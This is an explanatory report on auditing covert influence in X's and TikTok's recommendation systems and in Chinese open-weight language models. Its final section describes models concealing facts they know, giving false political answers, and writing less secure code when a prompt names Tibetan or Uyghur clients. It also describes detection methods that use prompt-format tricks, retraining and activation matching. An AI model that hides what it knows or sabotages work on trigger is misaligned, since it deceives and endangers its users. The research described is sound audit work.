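X published the weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* confirms that the release included the signal weights and made the public code 10 to 15 times larger. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's note, copies the values from the repository and cites the line of the file where one of them appears. A like still counts for 0.5 and a repost for 1. A reply has fallen to 5, and a report now counts for −234. The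 highest positive weight, 20, goes to copying a post's link.

With these numbers and the same invented probabilities, the photo scores 0.18 and the jibe 0.133, so their order reverses. This shows how much the ranking depended on the numbers that X withheld in January. It does not prove that X's feed became gentler between 2023 and 2026, because the newer model may produce quite different probabilities.

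People on X also misread the August numbers. They divided the weight for a report, 234, by the weight for a like, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code, explains the error. The weight applies to the probability that one particular viewer will report the post. Reports are so rare that this probability is usually tiny, so it needs a large weight to affect the score at all. According to a comment in X's code, the weights allow for how common each action is, so they don't purely reflect what the company values. The "40 times" in Antipov's headline is the correct ratio of the weights for a copied link and a like, but the same caveat applies.

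According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the weight for replies rises from 5 to 20 for an original post if the user and the author follow each other. This change alone would raise the jibe's score from 0.133 to 0.733.

The weighted sum is not the final score. Among the later adjustments are these:

- The program multiplies the score of a post from an account that the user doesn't follow by 0.75.
- An author's nth post in the same batch keeps a share of its score equal to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹, so the second keeps 62.5 percent and the fourth about 34 percent.
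- One post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around the fifteenth place, to give it a chance of being seen.

Neither *A Like Is Worth 0.5* nor the agency's note lists a weight or adjustment that names Musk or a party. Both are second-hand readings of the code, though they agree where they overlap. One rule does concern politics, a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations. The programmers quoted the relevant statute in a comment above it, so a Brazilian voter who finds the rule in the published code can also read the reason given for it.

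Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems in which Grok predicts whether a post breaks the rules, saying spammers would exploit them. A post that fails the filters never appears, however high its score, so an auditor checking whether X suppresses a viewpoint would need to examine these systems first. X has also not released the full Phoenix model or its training data. It let outside specialists in recommendation systems read the code before publication, but this was not an audit of the live service. As with Grok's prompts, nothing in the repository proves that X's servers run the published code.

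X has also begun to show some users a page called "Under the Hood", which lists the labels attached to their account and posts over the past month that could limit their reach. The pilot covers a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and have posted ten times in the month. This record is more useful than the code to someone who suspects that X has quietly demoted them, because the code contains only the possible labels. The record is still reliable only if X reports the labels correctly.

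### Evidence from users' feeds

Researchers can also study what X shows people without examining its code. A 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* compared the For You feeds of 715 X users with their Following feeds, which are filled by accounts the users had chosen. The team surveyed the users on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and then rated the posts in both feeds on the same scale. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that X was more likely to promote posts into For You if they clashed with a user's values than if they matched them.

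In the researchers' explanation, which requires no political motive, people engage more with posts they disagree with, and the system treats engagement as interest. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the paper also found that X showed more enraging material to people who called themselves Democrats, for reasons that are unclear. The feed may have favoured one side, or Democrats may have engaged with such posts more often. Comparing feeds cannot show which, because each user's own behaviour shaped the feed.

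*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment with nearly 5,000 active users in the United States. In 2023 the researchers assigned them to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching users from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative on policy priorities, the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. It did not measurably change which party they identified with.

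Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The researchers found that this was likely because the algorithm had changed which accounts people followed. It promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media, and users exposed to it began to follow conservative activists. They kept following them after the algorithm was switched off, so the activists' posts still appeared in the chronological feed.

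Because the experiment assigned feeds at random, it is good evidence that the feed caused the change in opinion. It is much weaker evidence of why the feed behaved as it did. Conservative posts may have drawn more replies in 2023, conservatives may have bought more Blue subscriptions and so received more of the boost, or someone may have intended the result. Any of these would produce the same data. The experiment also tested the 2023 system, not the model that X adapted from Grok-1, so its findings may not apply to the current feed.

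A study of Musk's own account has a similar problem. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, two media researchers in Australia, found in 2024 that views of Musk's posts rose by 138 percent and reposts by 238 percent from about 13 July, a bigger rise than other prominent accounts saw. They suspected a change to the algorithm. But Trump survived an assassination attempt on 13 July, and Musk endorsed him the same day. The endorsement was widely reported, so one would expect a sudden rise in attention even without a change in the code.

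To choose between such explanations, an investigator would need records of what X changed and when, and the messages in which employees discussed the changes. The investigator could then run the old and new versions on the same posts. This material would be available only if X volunteered it, an employee leaked it, or an authority compelled the company to hand it over.

### The French investigation

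French prosecutors tried to obtain some of this. On 12 January 2025 they received two reports alleging that someone was using X's algorithm for foreign interference, according to Observador's *França abre investigação à rede X por suspeita de ingerência estrangeira* (2025). One came from Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament, who complained that the range of voices on X had narrowed, that the reasons for changing the algorithm were unclear, and that Musk had personally intervened in running the platform. The other came from a public-sector cybersecurity director, who said that a major change to the algorithm had filled the feed with hateful political content to skew democratic debate in France.

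Both reports allege covert influence, based largely on what appeared on the platform. Laurent Buanec, the head of X France, replied that month that X had clear, public rules against hate speech and had designed its algorithm to avoid offering such content.

On 9 July the Paris prosecutor's office opened a full investigation and assigned it to the gendarmerie. The suspected offences were tampering with an automated data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one, both as part of an organised gang. These are computer crimes, and it is not obvious how they apply to a company that changes its own software.

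The investigators asked for access to X's recommendation algorithm and to real-time data about all posts on the platform. On 21 July, X said through its government affairs account that it had not complied and had a legal right to refuse. It denied manipulating the algorithm and called the case politically motivated. It also cited its users' privacy and objected to the "organised gang" label, which gives French police wider surveillance powers.

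X objected mainly to the people it said would examine the material. It named David Chavalarias, a mathematician at the French research agency CNRS, and Maziyar Panahi, who had worked with him on earlier research. Chavalarias had led HelloQuitteX, a campaign that helped people move from X to other networks. In X's view, the result of an inquiry that relied on him was predetermined. Panahi told Reuters that he had no part in the investigation and that X had named him by mistake.

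The complaint about Chavalarias has some force. He has publicly urged people to leave X, so he has a stake in finding it at fault, and anyone analyzing a ranking system makes many choices that could tilt the result, such as which accounts to compare and over which dates. The request was also very broad, covering data on every post in real time, which seems well beyond what is needed to test a suspected change in the ranking.

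However, Chavalarias did not build the system and needs nothing from X. Few people study X's effect on politics closely without forming a view of it, and a suspect that could veto every critic would in effect choose its own examiner. X proposed nobody else in its statement. It could have offered a panel with members named by each side, or a confidential code review by an outside firm, as TikTok arranged with Oracle. Investigators could also have reduced the risk of bias by specifying the tests in advance and letting a second team repeat them on the same data.

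The prosecutors continued without X's cooperation. On 3 February 2026 they searched its French offices with Europol and the French police's cybercrime unit. Dnews' *Έλον Μασκ* reports that the prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to hearings in April and described the inquiry as a constructive effort to make X comply with French law. By then they had widened the inquiry to cover sexual content generated by Grok. A search can turn up emails and memos that may be evidence of intent, but a national office may not hold the ranking model or its training data.

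Musk did not appear on 20 April. On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge (The Straits Times, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*). The office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings, under formal investigation. The judges can summon them to do so or, if they do not appear, issue a warrant that also places them under formal investigation.

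Formal investigation is not a conviction or a decision to hold a trial. It would also help X on the point it raised in 2025, since French procedure lets a person under formal investigation see the case file and ask the judges to add an expert of their choice.

In late August, Johanna Brousse, who heads the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section, was again calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a book about her work due out on 2 September, according to Noude (2026) in *Elon Musk*. Her office had already officially requested this, and the decision is up to the judges. But publishing the book makes it easier for Musk to call the case political.

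### Inspection powers under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission can examine the algorithm more directly. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, puts the largest services under the Commission's supervision. Under Article 40 they must, on request, explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their recommender systems. Article 69 allows inspectors to enter a company's premises and demand access to its algorithms and explanations of how they work. Under Article 72 the Commission can order access to databases and algorithms for monitoring, and can appoint independent experts to help. It can fine a company up to 1 percent of its yearly worldwide turnover for refusing an inspection, and up to 6 percent for breaching the law's main duties.

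These powers avoid one weakness of the French case, because the Commission does not have to prove a crime or even intent. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks that their systems pose to elections and public debate, and a platform can breach that duty by accident.

In January 2025 the Commission told X to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and any recent changes to it by 15 February. It also ordered the company to preserve documents about future changes until the end of the year, and asked for access to some of X's technical interfaces to study how posts spread. A preservation order is useful for investigating covert influence because records of who asked for a change, and why, are easy to delete. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation to X's switch to a ranking system based on Grok.

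The penalty in this case concerns other duties. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over misleading blue checkmarks, a deficient public database of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to fix the database and researchers' access to data. *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches* (Pala, 2026) lists the main commitments on data: free and timely API access for eligible researchers, and terms that no longer forbid them to scrape public posts.

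The plan does not open the ranking system, but it affects the evidence available from users' feeds. Narayanan noted in 2023 that Twitter had dismissed its algorithmic transparency team and nearly ended outside research through its programming interface. With that data available again, researchers could track how far different accounts' posts travel and check thousands of accounts at once for a sudden change like the one in July 2024.

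The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reports that the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, found the changes proposed in X's plan only partially adequate and the audit measures insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points that X has to take into account. X has six months to carry it out, and must then commission an independent audit, send the Commission the results and follow any recommendations in full.

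## TikTok: confidential source code review by Oracle

In August 2022 TikTok proposed to the US government that Oracle, an American software and cloud company, review all its source code in confidence, including the code that recommends videos. The government decided this was not enough. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to sell the US business or face a ban on the app. A new company has run TikTok in the United States since January 2026. It licenses its algorithm from ByteDance, and Oracle is both its security partner and one of its owners.

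### Two separate concerns

About 170 million Americans use TikTok. In its brief to the appeals court, the Justice Department (2024) warned that China could force ByteDance to hand over these users' locations, contacts and private messages. It also warned that China could secretly control the recommendation algorithm, which ByteDance maintained in China, and so shape what Americans watch.

The two concerns need different safeguards. Stolen data has to leave the country, and whoever runs the servers can watch the outgoing traffic. Influence over the feed requires no such transfer, because ByteDance could alter the feed through an ordinary software update, or an employee could promote chosen videos by hand.

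The D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024) records that the government had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The government did say that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China at Beijing's demand. The court also found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content on China's orders. This makes covert influence a plausible risk but doesn't establish that American users were subject to it.

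Some researchers have looked for signs of covert influence in TikTok's content. The Justice Department's brief cites a 2023 report by the Network Contagion Research Institute that compared how often certain hashtags appeared on TikTok and on Instagram. Subjects that are politically sensitive for the Chinese government, such as Tibet and the Uyghurs, were much rarer on TikTok, even after allowing for Instagram's larger volume of posts. The main objection is that Instagram is several years older, so its totals include posts about events that happened before TikTok had many users. The two apps' users also differ in age and country. A fairer test would count posts by similar users over the same period, but it still could not separate what TikTok's algorithm promoted from what its users chose to post.

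### The review TikTok proposed

TikTok negotiated a plan with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign investments for security risks. The plan became known as Project Texas, after the location of Oracle's headquarters. Its central feature was a separate subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS). Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that the USDS board would answer to CFIUS, not ByteDance.

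ByteDance would continue to write the code. Each version would then go through several steps, which Christopher Simkins, a security consultant who had once represented the Justice Department on CFIUS, set out for TikTok in a sworn declaration (2024):

1. ByteDance gives Oracle the source code and a list of every module in it. Oracle reads the code in a "Dedicated Transparency Center". By TikTok's own timeline, the first of these opened in Maryland in January 2023.
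2. Oracle scans the code automatically, compares any open-source parts with the public originals, and reads selected portions by hand. It has 180 days to finish the first review.
3. Oracle and USDS compile the approved code, turning it into a program that can run, and test its behaviour in a secure environment.
4. Oracle delivers the app directly to the app stores, according to TikTok's page *About Project Texas*, and hosts the rest of the platform in its own cloud.
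5. When ByteDance sends an update, the reviewers compare it with the version they have already approved. Another outside firm, the Source Code Inspector, checks that Oracle and USDS have done their work properly.

Outsiders could not confirm that xAI's and X's servers ran the published text or code. The third and fourth steps would address this problem by having the reviewer build and run the program.

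USDS would also train and control the recommendation system in Oracle's cloud. USDS and Oracle would audit both the system and any promotion of videos outside it against TikTok's published policies. A council of outside experts on social media and free speech would review the rules for human moderators.

Code that failed inspection could not run. If the recommendation code or its data did not match the policies, Oracle and a separate monitor would report this to the USDS board. The board, Oracle or the government could then call for an outside audit. The government could also order a temporary shutdown in certain cases, for example if TikTok released unreviewed code or stopped Oracle from inspecting code.

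TikTok put parts of the plan into practice without waiting for an agreement. In August 2022, Axios' *Scoop* reported that Oracle had begun "regular vetting and validation" of the models that recommend and moderate videos. BNN Bloomberg's *TikTok will soon grant Oracle full access to code, algorithm* reports that by May 2023 Oracle had inspected only portions of the source code, and TikTok was promising full access soon.

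### The government's objections

David Newman, a senior official in the Justice Department's National Security Division, gave the government's reasons in a 2024 declaration. ByteDance had told the government in 2022 that TikTok's source code ran to 2 billion lines, which Newman compared with about 50 million for Windows. Oracle estimated that it would need three years to review the code even if nothing changed, and ByteDance changed it regularly.

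He also argued that even a perfect review would not be enough. TikTok's employees can "heat" a video, which means manually boosting it into more people's feeds, and viewers cannot see which videos have been heated. The heating tool has an ordinary commercial use, so finding it in the code is not evidence of wrongdoing. A reviewer cannot tell from the code which videos someone chooses to heat, and so cannot tell whether the tool is being used to serve China.

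Looking at the feed would not show whether China had influenced it, either. Newman imagined that a foreign adversary invades an American ally, and videos criticising US ties with that ally spread on TikTok. The videos might be spreading because they are popular, because TikTok's curators consider them newsworthy, or because China ordered their promotion, and all three would look much the same from outside. Oracle also could not see ByteDance's conversations with Chinese officials, which Chinese law could oblige the company to keep secret.

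Finally, Newman pointed out that the shutdown power was narrow. Most violations that could trigger it were obvious, such as failing to set up USDS or to pay Oracle. The government could not use it merely over concerns about the algorithm, so TikTok could keep running if reviewers suspected manipulation but could not prove it.

### Reading two billion lines

Newman did not say how many reviewers Oracle's estimate assumed, but the scale is easy to work out:

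reviewers needed = lines of code ÷ (lines per reviewer per day × working days)

The table assumes that one person can read 1,000 lines a day closely enough to notice a disguised preference, and works 250 days a year. It uses the figures from the two declarations, including Simkins's 18.6 million lines for the iPhone app.

| Code to review | Time allowed | Lines per working day | Reviewers needed |
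|---|---|---|---|
| Whole platform, 2 billion lines | 3 years (750 working days) | 2.67 million | 2,667 |
| Whole platform, 2 billion lines | 180 days (about 125 working days) | 16 million | 16,000 |
| iPhone app, 18.6 million lines | 180 days (about 125 working days) | 148,800 | 149 |

If Oracle had assigned 500 people for the full 180 days, they would have read about 3 percent of the platform's code by hand and left the rest to software. Automated scanners are good at finding known kinds of security flaw, but they are much less suited to judging whether a ranking rule favours a government, because such a rule may contain no coding errors.

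Updates would slow the review further. If ByteDance changed just 0.1 percent of the lines, or 2 million, each working day, the 2,667 reviewers would spend three quarters of their time on the changes, and their first full reading would take about 12 years instead of three. An approval also covers only the version the reviewers saw. In the toy news program described earlier, changing one number from 0 to 5 put a favoured source at the top of the list.

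Senator Edward Markey (2026), a Democrat who had opposed the 2024 law, described a harder case in a letter to TikTok's new US company, in which ByteDance disguises a malicious change to the algorithm as an urgent security fix. Reviewers could take their time and leave users exposed to the supposed flaw, or approve the update quickly and risk missing the change.

### TikTok's reply

Simkins called the comparison with Windows "apples to oranges". Windows runs on one computer, while the 2 billion lines covered TikTok's servers as well as its app. Google reportedly had about as much code nearly ten years earlier. Simkins had set up reviews of systems at least as large, and said the difficulty depended more on how the code was organised than on its length. Reviewers could skip open-source parts that matched the public originals, and after the first review they could focus on changes.

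This is a fair answer to Newman's figures, which overstate the difficulty of the task, but it is less convincing on covert influence. The review of the recommendation code was meant to stop anyone from tampering with the system once USDS had put it into use. Its purpose, according to Simkins himself, was "not necessarily to inspect how the recommendation algorithm makes decisions". TikTok relied on its other safeguards for those decisions: training in the United States, control by USDS, and audits against its policies.

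Simkins gave a similar answer on heating. Each promotion campaign had an identification number and would need USDS's approval, and Oracle and the monitor could check the records afterwards. These records would make manipulation riskier, and an auditor could use them to see whether the promoted videos favored one side. But they would show only that somebody promoted a video, not necessarily why. If TikTok's policy allowed employees to promote newsworthy videos, promoting a propaganda video about a real event might comply with it.

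The two declarations also differed in their assumptions about compliance. Simkins asked whether the agreement would work if everyone implemented it as written, while Newman doubted that ByteDance would comply or that the government would detect violations. Simkins replied that the government could at least trust Oracle, which would carry out the most important safeguards.

### What the courts decided

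The two sides disagree about how the talks ended. Axios' *Inside TikTok's court filings* (2024) reports that TikTok's lawyers complained that CFIUS began backing away from the talks in August 2022 and never explained why. But Newman listed meetings and emails in the months that followed. On 6 March 2023, officials told TikTok that its proposal was insufficient and that ByteDance would have to sell.

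TikTok challenged the 2024 law under the First Amendment, arguing that Oracle's review was a less restrictive alternative to a forced sale. The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge on 6 December 2024. It treated the review's adequacy as a national security judgment and deferred to the government's view, without finding that the review would fail.

The judges also rejected the option of requiring TikTok to disclose more, agreeing with the government that disclosure cannot remedy covert manipulation. They added that TikTok's proposal would raise its own free speech questions, because the government's oversight role, including the shutdown power, would involve US officials in the daily running of a major communications platform.

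In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law because of the concern about user data. It did not decide whether the risk of covert influence would have justified the law by itself, so its ruling offers little guidance on whether a code review can address that risk.

### The 2026 joint venture

President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement of the law while his administration arranged a sale. Associated Press' *Larry Ellison's Oracle set to spearhead U.S. oversight of TikTok algorithm* (2025) reports that White House officials said in September 2025 that Oracle would receive a copy of the algorithm. An official promised that the algorithm would be "fully inspected" and then retrained on US data, according to Courthouse News. A spokesperson for the House committee on China objected that the law allowed no shared algorithm with ByteDance. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Oracle's Role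 in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) suggests that others saw little new in the plan.

The deal closed on 22 January 2026. According to Forrester's *TikTok Seals The Deal With New US Joint Venture*, Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and MGX, together hold about 45 percent of the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, and ByteDance keeps just under 20 percent. The joint venture sets the moderation policies. Its founding announcement, which Silver Lake reproduces, says it will "retrain, test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on US user data in Oracle's cloud.

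Retraining changes the model's weights, so it could weaken a preference that ByteDance had trained into them. If the joint venture adjusts ByteDance's trained model, some of the old preferences may survive. If it trains a new model with ByteDance's code, that code still determines what the model learns to predict and which filters apply afterwards. The US data may also reflect the previous algorithm's slant, because it records how people reacted to videos that algorithm had picked for them.

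MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also raise a legal problem in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*. ByteDance appears to keep ownership of the underlying algorithm, and the licence might bar the joint venture from removing certain controls. Outsiders cannot rule this out without seeing the terms. MacCarthy and Schonander want the joint venture to publish them and to let independent researchers test the feed. The 2022 proposal is easier to examine because the appendix filed with the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) includes a redacted copy.

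Little is public about how the safeguards work in practice. On 29 May 2026, four months after the deal closed, Senator Markey (2026) wrote to Oracle that the company had refused his staff's repeated requests for a briefing. The joint venture had said only that Oracle would "assist" with the code review. Markey asked Oracle to say by 18 June whether its employees read any code themselves, whether anyone had finished reviewing the code that ByteDance originally licensed, and which models the joint venture would retrain and when. Markey's office (2026) still estimated the code at 2 billion lines, so earlier calculations based on that figure also apply to the joint venture.

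The founding announcement promises that outside experts will audit and certify the joint venture's privacy and cybersecurity program. The standards it lists, such as ISO 27001, are about protecting information, so a company could meet them in full even if its feed favoured one government's view of a war.

By July, government lawyers had concluded that officials could use TikTok on government devices again. They reasoned that ByteDance no longer "owned" the app within the meaning of an earlier ban, an argument that the technology blog Techdirt ridiculed. The lawyers' conclusion depends on who holds the shares, so it is not evidence that anyone has checked the algorithm.

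Oracle did not write TikTok's algorithm, and it has engineers and access that most outside auditors lack, but it is not an independent reviewer. It was already TikTok's paid supplier under Project Texas, and it now owns part of the business. If its staff found that the algorithm favoured China, reporting it could reduce the value of Oracle's investment and drive away a large cloud customer. Oracle also has reasons to be honest, since it sells to the US government and could lose that business if it concealed a finding. Without a published review or a second reviewer, outsiders cannot tell which incentive is stronger.

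The safeguards are also designed to detect influence from China. The new owners could steer the feed towards their own interests, and this would be covert influence too if they did not tell users. There is no evidence here that they have done so, but a code review that one of those owners assists with is poorly suited to detecting such influence.

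## Chinese open-weight models: tests for state-approved political content

Anyone can examine DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models or Moonshot AI's Kimi models without permission because the developers publish the weights, whereas Oracle needed TikTok's cooperation to read its code. Chinese law requires AI services to respect the state's political line, so researchers know what kind of influence to look for and whose interests it would serve. Many people outside China now use these models. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of global usage in late 2024 to more than 45 percent by June 2026, according to data from OpenRouter, a platform for developers.

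### What downloadable weights allow

A tester who downloads the weights can run the model without the company's system prompt and filters. Unlike a chat service, the downloaded copy stays the same, so the tester can ask one question hundreds of times, and other people can repeat the test years later.

Some developers also publish both a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a tuned version that answers questions. A slant that appears only in the tuned version probably comes from the later training. Downloaded weights also give testers white-box access, so they can read the model's activations and retrain it. If the model starts to state a fact after extra training that never mentioned it, the model must have learned the fact earlier, and something was keeping it out of the answers.

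Developers usually keep the training data and the instructions for grading answers private. Testers can therefore show what a model does, and sometimes at which stage of training it learned to do it, but they can seldom show who asked for it.

### A public law with hidden effects

China issued its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in the summer of 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises the main provisions. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator, the CAC, before launch. In 2024, 238 services completed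 this filing. Article 21 makes violations punishable under existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

The regulator also checks how models answer. Realtid's *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*, citing a 2024 Axios report, describes a requirement to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of them concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. After a 2025 campaign, the CAC announced that some companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. This is unusually direct evidence that developers restrict political answers on purpose.

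The influence is less obviously covert. Anyone can read the Measures, English translations exist, and journalists have covered them widely. A user who asks DeepSeek about Tiananmen Square to see what happens already expects a restricted answer. Still, the US House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote that DeepSeek's model "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law", and influence can be covert even when the law requires it.

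The law states its goal but doesn't identify which answers it affects. Qwen's answer to CBS was that there are no forced labour camps for Uyghurs in China, and nothing in that answer would suggest a legal restriction to a user who knows little about Xinjiang. Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao. Users also may not know that they are using a Chinese model. Uber Eats has said that its search and delivery functions run on Qwen, and Airbnb's chief executive has said the same of the company's customer service chatbot.

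The legal requirement is therefore public, but its effect on a particular answer is usually hidden from foreign users. Some answers do reveal the restriction. Qwen, for example, sometimes responds to questions about Tiananmen with a reminder that questions should comply with the relevant laws.

### Comparing models and languages

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, running each question in 100 separate conversations. They took the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time.

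Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

A weak model might also refuse or make things up, so Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these, so general weakness cannot explain all of the gap on sensitive questions. Each model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If gaps in Chinese-language training text were the main cause, the language of the question should have mattered more. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

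Language mattered much more in some later tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, measures how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points a model goes along with. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, went along with about 26 percent of them in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, so an audit in English alone would have missed most of the problem. The model went along with very few in Spanish or Arabic.

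CAISI had tested three DeepSeek models two months earlier with a smaller set of questions, so the scores are not directly comparable. It reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the rates for DeepSeek V3.1 as 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models. The fourfold figure therefore still represents a fairly small share of the talking points.

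Counting refusals can also mislead. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers read 128 Chinese-language answers, 32 from each of four models. Qwen answered every political question, but 94 percent of its answers used the Chinese Communist Party's framing. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 78 percent. GLM-Z1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, answered all 32 questions accurately in English, but when asked in Chinese, it refused those about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong.

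In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the evaluation company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) tested newer models, including Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions. However, when Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes" and described the evidence as extensive.

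In a matched control, Ozerov also kept the questions the same and changed a line in the system prompt about where the company using the model was based. Saying the company was in the United States generally made Chinese models less favourable to China. An American company that tests a Chinese model in English, in its own offices, may therefore see the mildest version of the model's behaviour.

His scores depend partly on a political judgement. An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with an official position, describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or sides with government authority. A true statement that matches an official position could raise the score, so the score does not measure only falsehood.

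### Restrictions in the service and in the weights

Pan and Xu used the models through APIs, where a filter could have caused some of the refusals. *R1dacted* (2025) describes tests of R1 on local machines. The model still refused some questions about Chinese politics and answered others with stock praise of China. In both cases it skipped the reasoning it normally writes first. No filter on DeepSeek's servers could have caused this, so at least part of the restriction is in the weights.

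A later study, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), seems to contradict this. It put 100 sensitive questions about China to several models and measured how far each model's answers differed from those of a mostly Western comparison group. DeepSeek-R1 stood out in every category, but a copy of R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. DeepSeek's own service may add restrictions to those in the weights, and the restrictions in the weights may have been too mild for this measure to detect. Amazon's service may also have presented the questions to the model in a different format.

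Prompt format can greatly affect test results. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) removed the markers that normally separate the user's words from the model's and had Qwen3 continue a plain text in which an "Unbiased AI" was about to speak. Its responses then included many more of the facts that they usually left out or denied.

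The main experiment used retraining to find out what information two Qwen3 models contained. The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept those that Qwen3 answered least accurately, using 90 of them for the final test. They took more than 1,500 reference facts from answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and checked them with a Google model. They then trained the Qwen models on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to China. Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model stated 26 percent of the facts before this training and 73 percent after it.

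The extra training contained none of these facts, so the model must have known them already, and much of its silence was not due to missing knowledge. However, the researchers chose questions that Qwen3 answered badly, so 26 percent does not describe its answers to political questions in general. Any errors or omissions in GPT-4.1-mini's account of Chinese history would also affect the results. None of the techniques the researchers tried removed every false answer.

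Comparing base and tuned models suggests that the state-approved content comes from the later training. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers adjusted the base version of Qwen2.5 until its activations matched those of the tuned version on harmless text. The two versions then also matched on other subjects, but remained far apart on sensitive questions about China. The same procedure on Meta's Llama 2 produced no such gap. The researchers did not call the difference deliberate, because such a comparison cannot show whether the developer intended it or it was a side effect of training.

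### CrowdStrike's test of insecure code

The distinction between intention and side effect is central to a widely reported study of DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the security company had the model write code for 50 programming tasks. The researchers varied only the client that they named in the system prompt, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. They tried 121 versions of the prompt and ran each one five times per task:

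121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250 requests per model

Another language model then rated the security of the code. CrowdStrike checked the model's ratings against a person's ratings of 85 answers and found the model 91 percent accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

When the prompt contained no trigger words, 19 percent of R1's code was vulnerable. Lawfare reports a rate of 16 percent for a Western open model under the same conditions. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent, a relative increase of 43 percent, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code.

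The controls are good in several respects. A client's location should not affect how a programmer stores a password, and CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, so DeepSeek's online filters could not interfere. But the report gives only the baseline rates of insecure code for the Western models, so readers can't tell how much the same words affected them.

Chance may also explain part of the Tibet result. Each version of the prompt produced at most 250 answers, so 27.2 percent is at most about 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also came from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large in roughly 3 of every 100 comparisons, and CrowdStrike tested more than 100 versions. The company calls several effects statistically significant but does not say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. The effect was strongest for subjects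 sensitive to the party, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation.

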